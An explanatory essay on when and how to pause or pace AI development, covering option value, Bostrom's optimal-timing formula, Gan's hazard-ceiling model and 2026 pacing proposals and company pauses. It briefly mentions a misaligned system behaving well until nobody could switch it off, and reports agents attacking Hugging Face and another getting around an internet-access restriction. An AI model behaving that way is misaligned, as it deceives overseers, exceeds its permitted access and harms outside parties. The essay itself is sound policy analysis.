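In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it has flooded the valley it can't restore it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping both choices open has extra value, which economists call option value.

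Suppose a new AI system would earn 10 in its first year. After that, it has an 80% chance of proving safe and earning another 100, and a 20% chance of proving harmful and costing 100.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 | 70 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw the system if it proves harmful | 10 + 0.8 × 100 | 90 |
| Wait a year, learn whether it is safe, then decide | 0.8 × 100 | 80 |
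| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 | 60 |

If deployment is irreversible, waiting a year to learn more gives up 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20. If the owner can withdraw the system before it does the damage, deploying at once is better. If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting only loses the 10.

If tests catch only half of the harmful systems, the value of waiting falls to 70, the same as irreversible deployment. Waiting can also be worthwhile without new knowledge if people use the year to make the system safer, but in this example they would have to reduce the chance of harm from 20% to below 15%. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the knowledge or protection it brings outweighs what people give up in the meantime.

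Releasing a hosted model is close to the reversible case, while publishing a model's weights is the irreversible one. Confusing the two is dangerous. If a misaligned system behaved well until nobody could switch it off, deploying it would seem reversible and worth 90, when it was really worth 70 or much less.

Winter and Bullock (2026) apply similar reasoning to regulation in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear.

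### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied how fast society should adopt a transformative technology when it learns about the harms over time. They found that adoption should usually be gradual, so that society can discover harms before it depends too much on the technology. Joshua Gans (2025) objected that people may learn about some harms only by using AI. In that case, a laboratory delay would be like the last row of the table, and a small release that the developer could reverse would be better.

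These two findings are compatible for harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, which first appear in small numbers. A limited release would reveal much less about a system that behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction.

Charles Jones (2024) asked how much existential risk faster growth could justify. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises his model, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Suppose someone values their present life at 100. If great wealth would raise that value to 150, they should accept up to a one-in-three chance of death to get it. If wealth would raise it only to 105, they should refuse any risk above about 5%. Jones found that people would tolerate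 far more risk if AI also lengthened their lives.

### The case against delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, an immediate launch would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If they would have only 60 years after a successful launch, that threshold falls to 33%.

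Launching immediately can still be worse than launching later. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The annual death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. The table uses his death rates, m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400.

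| Risk of launching today | Safety work removes 2% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. When it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

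These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. When safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, the formula ends the wait once the risk has fallen to about 19%, partly because it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year (a death rate of 1/40). But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk was about 6%, or somewhat higher after a long wait, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

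Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks how delay affects humanity's survival. Delay gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also prolongs their exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that a superintelligence might remove. If those other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction a year and a launch today had a 90% chance of being safe, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it raised that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who gives future generations much weight should therefore accept far longer delays than those in Bostrom's table. Even so, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

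In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position he finds in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claim is narrower than that suggests. In the forum version of the paper, he emphasises that he has left out other important factors, and he doesn't think his models alone support any particular policy.

A country that slows down may also lose its lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and methods. *Radical Optionality* adds that strict rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. But moving fast doesn't protect a country's lead if a rival can steal its technology. The AI Futures Project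 thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out state hackers, so a slowdown might leave them further ahead if they used it to improve security.

Enforcing a pause also requires power. Bostrom worries that a strong control apparatus could push the world toward totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military. A temporary ban might also become permanent, especially if a global agreement left no country where development could continue. The ban would then be a form of lock-in, destroying the options it was supposed to preserve. An expiry date and rules that officials can't easily turn against one company would reduce these dangers. By the AI Futures Project's reasoning, a limit on computing power is safer in this respect than a risk assessment, because bias in an assessor's judgement is hard to prove.

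### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slowing down makes AI safer depends on where the danger comes from. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) between state hazard, the danger per month of having a system of a given capability, and step hazard, the danger of each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows.

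Suppose the present system has a state hazard of 0.5% a month, and the advance to the next one adds a step hazard of 3%. If the advance takes six months, the cumulative hazard is 3% + 3% = 6%. If it takes twelve, the cumulative hazard is 6% + 3% = 9%. Going at half the speed doubles the accumulated state hazard but leaves the step hazard unchanged, because the company still makes the same advance.

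A six-month pause before the advance would also add 3% to the risk. It would lower the total risk only if safety work during the pause removed more than half of the 6% still to come.

Gan finds one exception, when a company keeps adding chips during an early pause. The company then resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. In his main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. This assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If it is more dangerous, pausing while adding chips could raise the chance of catastrophe.

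### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to keep the monthly risk low without delaying AI so long that a rival takes the lead. His scenario begins with an automated coder and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control.

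The first promise is a limit on the hazard. The AI Futures Project suggests 1% a month for each company. Gan's simulations use a slightly higher limit of about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% altogether. The second promise is that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety research, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

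One policy starts with a year in which companies do only safety research. Their computing power quadruples in that year, so they can then carry out the original 18 months of development with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. However, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of what they would have received over five years.

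The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the Project gave its figures only "for the sake of example". Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan inferred it from the Project's guess that good regulation would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%, by treating that regulation as a 12-month pause. His model therefore shows what a regulator could promise if the Project is roughly right, but it can't show that safety research works.

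If the Project is wrong, slowing down could do harm. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing and the government limits the share of computing power that companies may use to improve their models, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points. This is because the companies spend longer with dangerous systems and gain no protection.

A monthly ceiling on risk can also sound stricter than it is. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 59%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its ceiling is enormous compared with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

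### Whether to pause early or late

In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the beginning. If companies use the pause to move their research computing to safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. About three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of development, and safety knowledge gained early helps reduce all of it. By about month 16, a pause with only the usual safety effort would raise the risk, because the current system would already be dangerous and little development would remain to benefit from the safety work.

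Bostrom prefers a late pause and summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly to AGI and then wait some months, or perhaps a few years, before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. After a year or so, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow.

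The two disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Gan also tried a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive during the 18 months and half of the early knowledge loses its value. In that case, the best time to start the pause is month 9, but waiting until then instead of pausing at the beginning lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. Choosing the wrong month would matter much less than not pausing at all.

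Bostrom also shows that a rule that responds to test results does better than a fixed launch date. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of catastrophe. If the results are independent, a system with a 20% risk has a 51% chance of passing three tests in a row, compared with 73% for a system with a 10% risk and under 1% for one with an 80% risk. Three such tests would therefore catch almost any system with an 80% risk but would do little to distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk. They would also be useless if a company had already decided to launch regardless of the results.

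### The proposals and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The AI Futures Project responded in August with four options for American regulation:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
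- Companies reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, e.g. 70% and 25%.
- Companies may use an AI model for AI research only if they finished training it at least, say, nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a ceiling on it.

The Project thinks a ceiling would be best if the government could run it well, but the first option needs the least preparation. Publication makes the second option enforceable. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from work on more capable models, but a company has little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research if its competitors will see the results.

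The Project calls for most of the extra time to come late in development, when AI itself could help with safety research. This bets on the research being productive. If the research achieves nothing, the third option raises the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points in Gan's scenario, because it prolongs the most dangerous period.

Company leaders then endorsed a slower pace without agreeing on how much slower. Amodei argued in a September essay that slowing down could give safety work another year or two. Altman replied that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as The New Indian Express reported. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) argues that democratic governments should decide the pace, rather than any one company.

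Some companies had already paused on their own. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late September, after another agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The September pause had apparently ended or narrowed by 1 December, when AISI published its test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

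Pauses this short leave little time for general safety research. At the start of Gan's scenario, two weeks of the usual safety effort would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. But OpenAI was trying to fix particular safeguards, and a good fix could reduce the risk much more than two weeks of average research. Making the restart depend on safeguards instead of a date also fits Bostrom's advice.

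Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead for such a pause, because no government has to enforce it and it ends when a competitor catches up. It can't last long, though, because he thinks any lead is only a few months. A longer pause would need competitors, and eventually China, to join. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement. Neither government would have to commit to a slowdown yet.

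### What short and long timelines imply

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around when an automated coder arrives. In August its members' median dates for that arrival ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether pacing should begin immediately. By their own reasoning, their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a strong argument for starting now.

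If timelines are that short, a government needs to start preparing before it has clear evidence. In Gan's scenario, the hazard passes the ceiling about 13 months after the automated coder arrives, and legislation can easily take longer. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. The Project thinks the US government could order a simple pause with almost no preparation, but only as a stopgap. Gan assumes that safety knowledge would grow half as fast as usual if companies used all their computing power to serve customers.

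Long timelines are a reason to hold the strictest measures back. A hard pause in 2027 would use up much of the American lead while AI systems were not yet very dangerous, and Bostrom warns that people who thought an early pause pointless might refuse a later one. Governments could use the extra years to improve security and develop ways of verifying how data centres are being used. They could also fund research into how much safety work reduces risk, which is the number Gan's results depend on most. Medical progress might also make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom calculates that if medicine slowed age-related decline by 90% within five years, people would be less likely to die during a 50-year wait for AGI than during a ten-year wait today.

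Nobody knows which timeline is right, so inexpensive preparation makes sense under both. If the loss from being caught unprepared is 20 times the expense of preparing, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 5%. The AI Futures Project suggests a trial in which companies reserve 5% to 20% of their computing power for published safety research. If AI progress then slowed, the government could end the trial, and the companies could use that computing power as they liked again.
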